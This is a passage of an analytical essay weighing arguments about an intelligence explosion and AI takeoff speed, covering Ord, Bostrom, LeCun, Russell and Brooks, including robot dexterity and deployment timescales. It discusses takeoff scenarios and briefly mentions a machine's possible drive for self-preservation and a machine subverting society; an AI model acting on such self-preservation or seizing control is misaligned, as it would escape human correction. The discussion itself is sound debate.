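Another problem is that the equation treats intelligence (I) as a quantity that can double, though it has no agreed unit. A commenter in the reading group asked how much cleverer a computer gets when its power increases. It might calculate twice as many square roots in the same time but forecast the weather only a few days further ahead.

Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo rating scale. But an Elo rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by the odds themselves. Ord sees no clear reason to prefer one description over the other.

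In the worked example, intelligence grows exponentially when p = 0. If we measure intelligence by the logarithm of I instead, the same machine with the same history improves linearly, which is the result for p = 1. So p depends partly on the machine and partly on the scale, and we can't say whether recalcitrance rises until we choose a scale.

Ord's partial reply is that a true singularity survives the change of measure. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. But this does not hold for every pair of measures. If a machine's average time between mistakes on some tasks becomes infinite, its accuracy on them has only reached 100%, and the machine may still be hopeless at other tasks.

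Some economists avoid the problem by measuring something that does have a unit. In a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026), which Ord describes, AI systems already do research as well as people, and the quantity that grows is their computational efficiency. If the programs become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. Growth is faster than exponential if this extra labour outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and slower if it doesn't. Researchers could use data to study whether it does. Ord observes, however, that the result would be an explosion in the quantity of research labour, and that there is still no model of growing intelligence.

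### The time each generation takes

Another weakness is that dI/dt = O/R treats improvement as continuous. In practice, somebody has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*.

He takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Suppose that AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, so that every doubling in chip speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years. This is possible only because the time needed for each new generation of chips shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit into four years. Each adds a finite amount, so no singularity can occur, however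 large the gains are.

Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving a model's initial training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system, so the gains would soon run out.

Improvement in separate generations avoids the infinity, but in the worked example with p = −1 it delays the explosion by only about six months. If improvement is continuous, intelligence becomes infinite after one year. Suppose instead that a new generation arrives every tenth of a year and keeps the same growth rate until the next one. Intelligence then reaches only about 6 after a year, but is above 16,000 after a year and a half.

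Ord himself thinks that recursive self-improvement will probably not set off an explosion, although he still finds one credible, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He finds it plausible that AI progress would speed up while the generation time was falling, continue exponentially at a faster rate once it stopped falling, and level off as the systems approached some limit. He also points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, which would be hard to manage even without an explosion.

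### LeCun's "utterly impossible"

LeCun has gone much further than these critics. In an argument with Yudkowsky on Twitter in 2023, he called a hard takeoff, the sudden leap to superhuman AI, "utterly impossible". He argued that until somebody had a halfway credible design for such a machine, talking about making it safe was like debating the sex of angels. He also said that people would not deploy it if they could not make it safe.

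Neither point shows that a hard takeoff is impossible. The lack of a design is a reason to doubt detailed predictions, including confident denials. A promise not to deploy a dangerous machine helps only if its makers recognise the danger in time, which they might not do in a fast takeoff. One reader of the exchange, who also found Yudkowsky's fastest scenarios far-fetched, replied that even those were very unlikely rather than impossible. He gave takeoffs lasting months a probability of more than 10%, depending on the definition, and thought that LeCun's confidence in people's ability to adapt implicitly ruled these out too. The reply seems right, because to call a hard takeoff impossible, LeCun would need to know that recalcitrance can't be low around human level, and he has no better measurement of it than Bostrom.

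LeCun gave a more definite reason in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that AI develops gradually in many fields, so a superhuman AI could not suddenly appear and dominate humanity. He also said that, except in mathematics and software development, current systems merely reproduce knowledge people have accumulated.

The exception is a problem for LeCun because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so progress in those fields would do most to speed up further progress. Benthall, who is skeptical of the explosion argument, notes that an explosion requires only the abilities that go into improving intelligence. A machine could therefore reach the crossover while being mediocre at plumbing and diplomacy. LeCun could answer that new ideas about the physical world are also necessary, and that mathematics and code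 won't supply them. That would be a much stronger argument for high recalcitrance than the observation that progress has been gradual.

Gradual progress is also compatible with an explosion. In the worked example with p = −1 and continuous improvement, intelligence never jumps. It reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine and 12 after eleven. An observer at six months could truthfully report steady progress, even though half the time before the explosion would have passed.

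Bostrom now allows for a less sudden process than the one that made his book famous. When Gulan Media (2026) asked him whether the danger lay in a sudden breakthrough or in a slow accumulation of power, he answered, "I think developments will be rapid." But in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that there may be no specific moment at which anyone launches superintelligence, and that it may instead arrive through many small advances spread across the economy. His advice there to pause before full deployment also implies a takeoff that lasts longer than a few hours, since one that finished within hours would leave no time to pause. The pauses that come out best in his models last from a couple of months to several years.

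## Russell's case that a few discoveries would be enough

Bostrom's equation describes what happens after a machine reaches human level, while Russell says more about how a machine would get there. He thinks researchers lack perhaps half a dozen ideas and that nobody can predict when those ideas will come. Once they do, he expects machines to be far ahead of people in some important ways almost at once, without first having to redesign themselves.

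### Moonshine

Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, started the Edge discussion by comparing the belief in a coming superintelligence to a religion. He also objected to forecasts based on the pace of progress, because someone who doesn't know how far away a goal is can't conclude from speeding up that he will reach it soon. Brooks had made a similar argument three days earlier in a Robohub essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), in which he told people to relax. Wei (2014), in *Human-level AI always 25 years away*, quotes Brooks's view that it is a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Brooks thought people were confusing real advances, such as programs that recognise cats, with the enormous task of building a machine with a will of its own.

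Russell replied to Brooks later that month in a short piece, "Of Myths and Moonshine", arguing that the crucial idea may come hours rather than centuries after an expert says "never". His example was nuclear power. In a speech on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei.

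The dates are right, although the exact day of the walk depends on Szilard's later memories. But only the idea came that quickly. Szilard did not yet know of any element that would sustain such a reaction. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei split, and Szilard showed in March 1939 that the splitting releases neutrons. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than nine years after the walk.

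The story does show that even the best expert's confident denial is weak evidence. Physicists had known since 1905 that atoms contain enormous energy, but Rutherford couldn't see how to release it. LeCun is in a somewhat similar position, since he accepts that machines will surpass people but can't see how LLMs would do it.

The story of Rutherford and Szilard doesn't show that a breakthrough in AI is near. People retell it because Rutherford was wrong, and they forget the experts who correctly dismissed other predictions. AI pioneers made the opposite mistake when they forecast human-level machines within twenty years. Szilard also needed only one idea, whereas Russell thinks AI needs several. If each of six independent discoveries had an even chance of being made in a given decade, the chance of all six being made in that decade would be (½)⁶, or less than 2%. Russell told the story again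 in his 2019 book and concluded, according to Human Journey's *Human Compatible*, that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", but it is also risky to bet that ingenuity will produce the discoveries by a particular date.

Russell wrote in 2014 that he needed only a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal possibility, so he was not making that second bet. The analogy is good enough for that purpose. His allies were cautious about dates as well. Yudkowsky co-founded the research institute MIRI, whose post *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) cites a survey of the most-cited AI scientists. Their median answer gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050. The post puts more of the probability on later years and reports that Bostrom agreed.

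### The missing ideas

In a 2018 interview, *Chapter 3. STUART J. RUSSELL*, the writer Martin Ford asked Russell what still stood in the way of AGI. Russell's book, published a year later, listed four or five major advances that were still needed. On Aventine's podcast *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell said the true number might be ten, but not a hundred.

One of these discoveries was a real understanding of language. As a test, Russell suggested having a machine read a chemistry textbook and then solve exam problems that were not multiple choice, showing its reasoning. It should then be able to do the same for physics and biology. In a Carnegie Council podcast (2020), he said he expected researchers to figure out language during the 2020s. The LLMs of 2026 can solve most textbook chemistry problems and show their working, so his forecast looks good. People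 still dispute whether the models do it "for the right reasons", as Russell required, and LeCun's remarks in Seoul suggest that he doubts it.

However, the way it happened does not fit well with what Russell had told Ford, that such breakthroughs have "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". Developers made most of the progress by training a 2017 network design, the transformer, on far more text with far more computing power. The main idea already existed when Russell called language an unsolved problem. He had described the same pattern in image and speech recognition, where the tools dated from around 1990 and people "just weren't using them properly". If nobody recognises a breakthrough until someone has scaled it up, it is hard to count how many are still missing.

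Russell also wanted *cumulative learning*, where progress has probably been slowest. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he complained that machines were always learning from scratch, whereas a scientist uses the theories she already knows to learn a new one. An LLM can now do something like this within a single task, by combining a document it has just read with what it learnt in training. But the network normally stays fixed after training, so whatever the LLM works out is lost unless software saves it as notes or the developers train the network again.

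Machines would also need to be able to invent *abstract actions*. In the *Stuart Russell* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell estimates that a five-year PhD takes about a trillion signals to the muscles. People don't plan at that level. They decide to write a chapter this afternoon, then divide the job into smaller steps. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could look 20 or 30 steps ahead, which in muscle signals would cover a few milliseconds. Russell thought the least understood part was how a machine could come up with the high-level actions. LLM agents can now plan and carry out software tasks that would take a skilled person hours, but they probably get most of their high-level actions from text in which people describe what they do. It is less clear how they would manage in a field that nobody had written about.

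The last item is *managing one's own thinking*, which means deciding what is worth thinking about. Russell's rule is that a machine should think about an option only if doing so might change its mind. Suppose a chess program has a safe move that certainly draws, worth half a point. It also has a risky move that it judges 40% likely to win and 60% likely to lose, worth 0.4 on average. If it had to choose at once, it would take the draw. But if it could analyse the risky move completely, it would play it when it found a win and otherwise fall back on the draw:

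0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.7

The analysis is therefore worth 0.2 of a point. Analysing a move that certainly loses is worth nothing. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, chose what to analyse in roughly this way. Developers have trained recent LLMs to write out long working before they answer, and to write more for harder problems. This is real progress on Russell's problem, although Ord's point about training applies here too, since this training works best where a computer can check the answer.

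### The reading argument

Russell doesn't expect machines to stop at human level once the missing ideas are in place. He told Ford that an AGI past kindergarten reading level would "shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done", because it could read every book. A person who read a book a week for sixty years would finish about 3,100 of the more than a hundred million available. The machine's owners could also copy what it had learnt to other machines. They might not have to wait for better hardware, since Russell told Aventine that computers were already powerful enough and the problem was that people didn't know how to program them.

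This resembles Bostrom's overhangs, but the machine doesn't have to improve its own design. Russell describes a single large jump, which is more plausible than an intelligence explosion.

About half of the prediction has come true. LLMs have read more than anyone could in many lifetimes and know something about almost every subject. But they did not go on to surpass people at everything, and developers have had to build much bigger data centres than existed when Russell said the hardware was sufficient. He could answer, perhaps rightly, that LLMs still don't read with real understanding. But if the only sign of real understanding is that a machine surpasses people, no amount of reading by machines that fail to do so could be evidence against his argument. His chemistry test is better because somebody can run it, and LLMs that mostly pass it have not surpassed people in the way he described.

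The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a more basic objection. According to an encyclopaedia article on Russell's book, *Human Compatible*, she doubts that a machine could surpass the generality and flexibility of human intelligence and still keep the speed, precision and programmability of a computer. Russell's argument that machines would overshoot human ability needs both. LLMs offer some support to both Mitchell and Russell. An LLM working unaided makes arithmetic errors that a pocket calculator never would, and its makers can't program it to be accurate as they would program payroll software. But it can pass the arithmetic to an ordinary program, and it is still fast and easy to copy. The trade-off seems real, but a machine can avoid much of it by using other software.

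### How fast and how soon

Russell has never relied on an intelligence explosion. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* notes that Russell argues for a much weaker claim than Bostrom and does not assume a very fast takeoff. Russell told Ford that there would be no "single finishing line". Machines would pass people in one area after another, and early AGI systems would be "very spiky", perhaps superhuman at strategy before they could understand a complicated text. These early systems would still need people to supply much of their knowledge and could not control the world on their own.

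This fits LLMs quite well, although reading came before strategy. It fits the reading argument less well, because if a machine can read with understanding and still have large gaps in its abilities, reading everything does not by itself make it superhuman at everything. Russell's best reply is that a machine doesn't need to be superhuman at everything, since people control the future of chimpanzees despite having a worse short-term memory in some respects.

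Russell told Ford that it felt "quite futile" to give a number for when AGI would arrive. When pressed, he would sometimes say that he expected it in his children's lifetime. He thought discoveries would come quickly, because more clever people were working on the problem than ever before. But he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a very visible failure, perhaps of self-driving cars, might make confidence in AI collapse again, as it did in the late 1980s.

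Russell told Aventine that AI might already have had a dozen or twenty breakthroughs of the right size and might need another five or ten. If the earlier ones took sixty years, the rest would take roughly 15 to 50 years at the same pace.

By 2026 Russell was much bolder, and Mint reported that he expected AGI in one to four years. Researchers may have found some of the missing ideas sooner than the old pace implied, or scale may have made them unnecessary, as it partly did for language. But the new estimate fits poorly with the lesson he draws from Szilard, that nobody can predict breakthroughs. Unless no more breakthroughs are needed, a forecast of one to four years deserves some of the same suspicion as a forecast of centuries. His demand that makers prove their systems safe doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

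### His replies to the sceptics

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Russell answers a long series of objections. Some are very weak, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world.

Russell was surprised to find AI researchers claiming that superhuman AI is impossible. AI100, a long-term study based at Stanford, had stated that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He asked what evidence could possibly show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. This is a good reply to the claim that superhuman AI is impossible, but neither Brooks nor LeCun makes that claim.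 Brooks suspects that people may not be clever enough to build such a machine, and Russell's point about atoms doesn't address that.

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, objected that it is too soon to worry about machines surpassing humans, and compared doing so to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start. In another of his analogies, which Time repeats, an alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an out-of-office reply.

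Brooks's "few hundred years" is a version of the same objection. If the machines were certainly 300 years away and preparation took 50, people could safely wait 250 years. So Russell's reply works only if Brooks might be badly wrong about the date, and the Szilard story is a reason to think he might be.

The asteroid comparison works less well against LeCun. Astronomers can measure the orbit of an asteroid they have discovered, whereas LeCun thinks there is not yet a design to make safe. Russell replies that engineers already build machines to pursue fixed objectives, and that this would go wrong however the machines were designed. His reply has some force because it concerns the goals people give a machine, not the details of its design.

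Russell has no separate reply to the objection that experts disagree. He comes closest when he answers Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who attributed fears about AI to ignorance. Russell points out that Turing, Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, all raised concerns. This rebuts the charge of ignorance, but a list of distinguished worriers is no better evidence about the future than a list of distinguished sceptics. Distinguished experts can be wrong, as Rutherford was about atomic energy.

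The article names LeCun and Brooks only in discussing whether machines will be dangerous, not how capable machines will become or how quickly. Russell disputes LeCun's claim that machines will have no drive for self-preservation unless people build one in. He also disputes Brooks's claim that a machine clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the harm it was doing.

Russell partly agrees with Brooks, who thinks people read too much into a machine's success at one task. Russell told Aventine that image-recognition programs scored 98% on a standard test, while people scored about 95% even after weeks of practice. MIT researchers then found that in many cases the programs did just as well when they could see only a few pixels around the edge of the picture and none of the object.

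## Brooks on competence, bodies and slow deployment

Long before deep learning, Brooks was suspicious of machines that look clever. His suspicion comes from robotics, where a program has to cope with a world that nobody has simplified for it. Since 2017 he has applied it to forecasts of a sudden leap in machine intelligence, which he thinks depend on a few common mistakes.

### Robots without maps

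In the 1980s, Brooks built robots with layered control systems. The bottom layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the lower ones worked without them, so the robot could function before Brooks added the next layer.

Reviewers disliked the theory behind this. Brooks recalls one who thought he had "little understanding of analytic thought". He kept the bad reviews on his office door for years. The field's main journal eventually published the paper, "Intelligence Without Representation", in 1991.

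Brooks's theory was that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess", he based this on how evolution "spent its time" (quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Rodney Brooks*). He dated vertebrates to about 550 million years ago, humans to 2.5 million years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago, so more than 99% of vertebrate history came before humans. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can perceive, move and stay alive.

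The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar observation in 1988, now called *Moravec's paradox*. Making a computer match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts is comparatively easy, but giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is very hard. Moravec argued that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, so we do them without noticing the work. Abstract reasoning is recent, and because we are bad at it, we think it must be difficult.

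Brooks claimed that perceiving and moving are harder to build than reasoning, which still looks right. He also claimed that reasoning has to be built on perception and movement. LLMs are strong evidence against that, because they learnt to write essays and programs without a body. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks concedes that LLMs managed this with none of the experience of the world that everyone had expected them to need, and says that such results made his head spin.

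The surviving claim, that abstract thought is the easy part of intelligence, is awkward for Brooks. If it is right, machines should surpass people at mathematics and programming long before they can tie a shoelace.

### The seven errors

Brooks posted "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI" on his website in September 2017 and adapted it for MIT Technology Review as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He begins with the forecaster Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978, nearly cancelled the programme several times, and first used it in war in 1991. GPS now helps keep electrical grids running. Brooks thinks people are overestimating AI again, as they did in the 1960s and 1980s, and probably underestimating its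 long-term prospects. Russell could agree with all of this, since Amara's saying doesn't specify how long the short run lasts.

**Imagining magic.** Brooks pictures Isaac Newton in his old college chapel, holding an iPhone. Newton sees light without fire, moving pictures and the pages of his own *Principia*. He doesn't know how the phone works, so he can't tell what it can't do. He might not guess that it needs charging, and he might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people treat AGI the same way. When he expresses doubts, they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, and nobody can refute that because nobody knows how to build AGI.

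This is a good objection to any scenario in which the machine thinks its way round every obstacle. It is weaker against Bostrom's points about copying and editing, because ordinary software can already be copied and edited. Not knowing a technology's limits can also lead us to underestimate it. Newton would have guessed wrongly about the phone's limits, but he would have been just as wrong to conclude that it couldn't do much. Brooks writes that "Nothing in the universe is without limit," but the limit on machine intelligence could still be far above the human level.

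Brooks's case is stronger when a proposal is concrete enough to check. In the original post, he notes that a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans* was, by its own account, less than halfway done. He tells people who hope to upload their brains that they will need to stay alive for another couple of centuries.

**Inferring competence from performance.** When people hear that a machine has done a task, they assume it knows everything a person who did the task would know. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume she also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether you can eat one and whether a three-month-old could play. In 2017 a program that gave the same caption could answer none of these questions. Brooks had already made this point in the title of his 2015 answer to Edge, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of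 AI's 21st Century Promise*.

Brooks gives a better example in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018). In 1961 a program by James Slagle, a doctoral student at MIT, outperformed MIT undergraduates in freshman calculus. A student who did that would probably cope with the next course, but 57 years later no program was close to earning an MIT degree. Examiners write exams for people, and assume without thinking about it that anyone who passes must also understand things the exam doesn't test.

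LLMs that accept pictures can now answer all of Brooks's Frisbee questions, so that example no longer works, but his distinction between performance and competence still holds. LLMs that could pass a bar exam have also invented court cases, which lawyers then cited to judges. We don't expect a qualified lawyer to invent cases.

It is unclear how anyone would recognise competence, because Brooks refuses to set a test for it. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, he writes "Down with performance as a measure" and proposes that informed people judge a machine after long experience with it. He fears that researchers would game any formal test, and they probably would. But without a test, a sceptic can always say that the machine lacks real competence, which is uncomfortably close to the fault Brooks finds in arguments from magic.

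Marvin Minsky used the term **suitcase words** for words that carry many meanings. "Learning" is one, since learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune. Brooks complained that people imagined machines learning a new subject as a child does, when engineers had to design a structure and prepare data for each one. That was a fair description in 2017, but developers have since trained a single kind of network on law, chemistry, poetry and code together. The complaint about separate structures is therefore out of date, though the machines still need far more examples than a child does.

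**Extending exponentials.** When Brooks was raising money for his laboratory at MIT, he showed sponsors how much music a $400 iPod could hold. Its capacity grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. If storage had kept doubling every year, it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256. Growth had stopped once people could carry all the music they wanted. Brooks thinks forecasters forget that exponential growth can end for either physical or economic reasons.

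He also explains that Moore's law lasted so long because a circuit only has to distinguish a charge from no charge, which it can do at smaller and smaller sizes. A robot that lifts boxes, however, has to be big enough to lift them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his guess that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, which might allow a fourfold fall in price, or two doublings compared with the dozens that computer chips had.

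Three years before Brooks published his list, MIRI answered a similar complaint from the physicist Lee Smolin, who had said on Edge that people worried about AI seemed to offer nothing but a prediction from Moore's law. MIRI replied that neither it nor Bostrom argued that way, and that most branches of AI had no good measure of progress to extrapolate from. This is mostly right about Bostrom, whose case depends on machines improving machines. Brooks's objection is stronger against people who extrapolate from benchmark scores.

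The iPod comparison is also weaker for AI than for music, because it is hard to say how much research ability would be enough. Brooks also called the success of deep learning "an isolated event", thirty years in the making. He allowed that there might be others, and LLMs could count as one, but the improvements have been frequent and rapid for isolated events.

**Hollywood scenarios.** In the film *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man who is reading a printed newspaper. The film-makers added robots but left the rest of the world unchanged. Brooks accuses pessimists about AI of making the same mistake when they imagine a dangerous superintelligence. He expects annoying machines to come first, then grumpy ones, and only later evil ones, with people adjusting along the way. He assumes there will be enough time between one kind of machine and the next. In a takeoff that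 lasted months, the next kind might arrive before any parliament had finished debating the last.

Brooks argues that nearly all innovations in robotics and AI take far longer to spread than people imagine. When he wrote, the US Air Force was still flying B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s and planned to keep them until at least 2040. He had seen factory computers running a version of Windows from 1990. Even new factories use a type of controller introduced in 1968, which technicians program as if wiring electrical relays. One major manufacturer told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

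Brooks says, though, that software is different. Companies like Facebook release new features almost hourly because another copy of a program costs next to nothing. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how much of AI's progress requires deployment in factories, vehicles and buildings.

### What was hard in 2018

Less than a year later, Brooks set out what a machine would need to match a person. He imagined two such machines, a robot that looks after an elderly person at home and a planner that could design a hospital's dialysis ward. He listed seven abilities they would need that AI at the time barely had, ordered roughly from the concrete to the speculative.

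| Ability | Brooks's example in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real perception | A vision system reads a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph sign | Much better at describing ordinary scenes, but altered images can still fool it |
| Real manipulation | Pulling car keys out of a pocket without looking | Robots do some practised tasks; nothing near a person's range |
| Reading a book | Knowing whether the pin or the carrot has the hole in it | LLMs handle such questions and whole books; people dispute how well they understand |
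| Diagnosing and repairing | Noticing that a toilet won't flush, or assembling furniture in a strange house | LLMs often diagnose well from a description; robots can't do general repairs |
| Relating behaviour to maps | Planning how patients and staff would move through a ward | Good navigation in prepared places; ordinary cluttered homes remain hard |
| Writing and debugging programs | Explaining a few lines from a text editor | LLMs do this every day |
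| Bonding with people | Mutual empathy between a person and a robot | Some people grow attached to chatbots; nobody has shown that anything is felt in return |

Brooks wrote most about programming, because some people expect a superintelligence to improve itself by rewriting its own code. He thought AI was "not even in the same galaxy" as this ability. To show why, he wrote a short routine that reverses a linked list, a chain of data in which each item holds the address of the next. He replaced the meaningful names with single letters and sent the code to two colleagues. One ran it, crashed it repeatedly and guessed that it was stepping through a list. The other looked at the code, suspected that it reversed a list and confirmed this by working through the steps on paper.

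Brooks wrote that if an AI could understand either version, every programmer would have it in his editor. LLMs were able to do this within about five years, and many programmers now have them in their editors.

Robot hands have improved much less. In 2018 Brooks compared the gripper on a robot arm he had programmed at Stanford in the 1970s with one his company was selling in 2017. Both used the same basic mechanism to slide two parallel fingers together and apart. His target for robots was the dexterity of a six-year-old, who can tie shoelaces, use chopsticks, dress a doll and safely pick up a cat. He had already named that target in 2005, when he spoke to Spinney for *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*.

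Moravec's paradox predicted the last eight years better than Brooks's list did. Brooks listed manipulation second and programming sixth, among the more speculative items, but programming came first by a wide margin.

Brooks's scepticism has held up well for robot carers and for machines that could do everything people do, since both need all seven abilities. But a machine that does AI research mainly has to read and write programs, which are two of the abilities that have improved most. Brooks himself argued that a machine couldn't improve itself by rewriting its code until it understood the code, and that obstacle has largely gone.

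This doesn't mean an LLM can now improve itself at will. Its abilities lie mostly in billions of trained numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Changing them usually requires the slow training that Ord describes. Brooks was wrong about how far away the skill was, but it may also matter somewhat less than he and the people he criticised supposed.

### Why watching won't teach a hand

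In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* (2017), Brooks observes that people using software make up for whatever the program gets wrong, much as they do for small children. Robots interest him as a test of AI because nobody does this for a robot at a jammed door. After the 2011 tsunami, iRobot sent six robots to the Fukushima nuclear plant, where they opened doors and sent back pictures of pressure dials. Their software could build maps and retrace a path, but human operators told them how to work each unusual door handle. The humanoids that walked and chatted on stage in those years were no use there. Brooks says they typically needed about six hidden operators and props placed to the millimetre.

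Companies are now spending enormous sums to make humanoids that can do any manual job. In his 2025 essay on dexterity, Brooks calls the idea that they will succeed within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Edwards (2025) quotes part of this phrase in the headline *Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is ‘pure fantasy’*. Tesla and Figure, another robot maker, had announced that they would train their robots largely on video of people using their hands, but Brooks thinks video leaves out most of what matters.

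Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on touch. He describes an experiment from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish physiologist, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long, although she can still see and feel the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 at each fingertip, and robot hands have nothing comparable.

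But why shouldn't a network learn to do without touch, as LLMs learnt to do without bodies? Brooks answers that the successes of deep learning depended on engineers who had prepared the data with human senses in mind:

- For speech, they cut the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into bands of frequency, using methods from telephone engineering that keep what a listener needs.
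- For images, they used networks modelled partly on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, which treat a cat in the corner of a picture like a cat in the middle.
- For text, a first program breaks the language into about 50,000 common pieces, and GPT-3 then turns each piece into 12,288 numbers that capture how it resembles the others.

In each case people had already spent decades or centuries working out how to record the signal and send it to someone else. Nobody has done this for touch, so there is no standard way to store the feeling of a key in a pocket and play it back.

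The part about preparation is probably overstated. Researchers have since used more data to train good image recognisers with much less built-in visual structure. The lack of recordings is a more serious problem. People had filled the internet with text for their own reasons, but there is no comparable archive of what hands feel, so somebody would have to make one.

Brooks also doubts that companies are teaching robots the right thing. Most methods teach a robot to go straight from what it currently senses to an action. A person feeling for keys seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot may also have to learn to make such plans.

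Brooks doesn't deny there has been progress. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who describes how people guide a robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, then train a network to imitate them. This works for folding towels, which needs little force and tolerates errors of a centimetre or more. Holson has proposed fifteen harder tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Brooks also picks out an experiment at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints.

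Several readers objected in the comments below the essay. One mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity was very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Another argued that robots could use infrared, ultrasound or other signals instead of touch, as software companies had found substitutes for data they lost. Brooks did not dispute this, because he was criticising reliance on ordinary video alone. A third pointed out that sceptics had once said machines could never master language from text alone. That is a fair precedent, though the same reader thought collecting enough data on hands might take trillions of dollars and a century.

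Humanoid robots can injure people when they fall, a separate problem that their makers have to solve before people can work beside them. Today's walking robots use powerful motors to stay upright, correcting every wobble, and when one falls, its metal legs can swing out with a lot of energy. Small robots make larger ones seem safer than they are. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy. Its fall releases about sixteen times as much energy, because the weight also drops twice as far. He tells people to stay three metres away from walking humanoids.

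A commenter who appeared to work for the maker of Digit, a walking warehouse robot, disagreed with Brooks about the timing. The company kept its robots physically separate from workers, as factories do with other industrial machines, and considered two years a conservative estimate for a version that could safely leave its enclosure. Brooks was not persuaded and replied, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not." He had been too close to an earlier Digit when it fell over.

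Brooks has a commercial interest here. Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers if humanoids are about to take all the jobs. But in a talk that same month, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, he called this a golden age for deploying robots, because phones and electric scooters have made cameras, motors and batteries cheap. He expects plenty of robots to be called "humanoids" in fifteen years, including many with wheels and two-fingered grippers, because people will use the word more broadly.

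Brooks was no more optimistic by the middle of 2026, when he wrote that nobody had shown a robot that could reliably help an old person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet, even if it did only one of these tasks. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* extends his pessimism about robot hands beyond 2036. This is one expert's opinionated reading of the field, but a single robot that did these care tasks dependably in strangers' homes would refute it.

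### Research, hype, deployment and the economy

In August 2026, Brooks tried to explain why forecasts so often go wrong. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* separates four processes that he thinks people confuse.

A new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Brooks traces neural networks from a first model of the neuron in 1943, through the version that became standard in 1960, to the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 and then to LLMs. Once an idea works, researchers often rush in and make important refinements every six months or so. Anyone who starts watching then will overestimate the normal pace of research.

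Hype can grow within months. Brooks saw no advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco buses in mid-2025, and a year later nearly all the AI advertisements he saw were about them.

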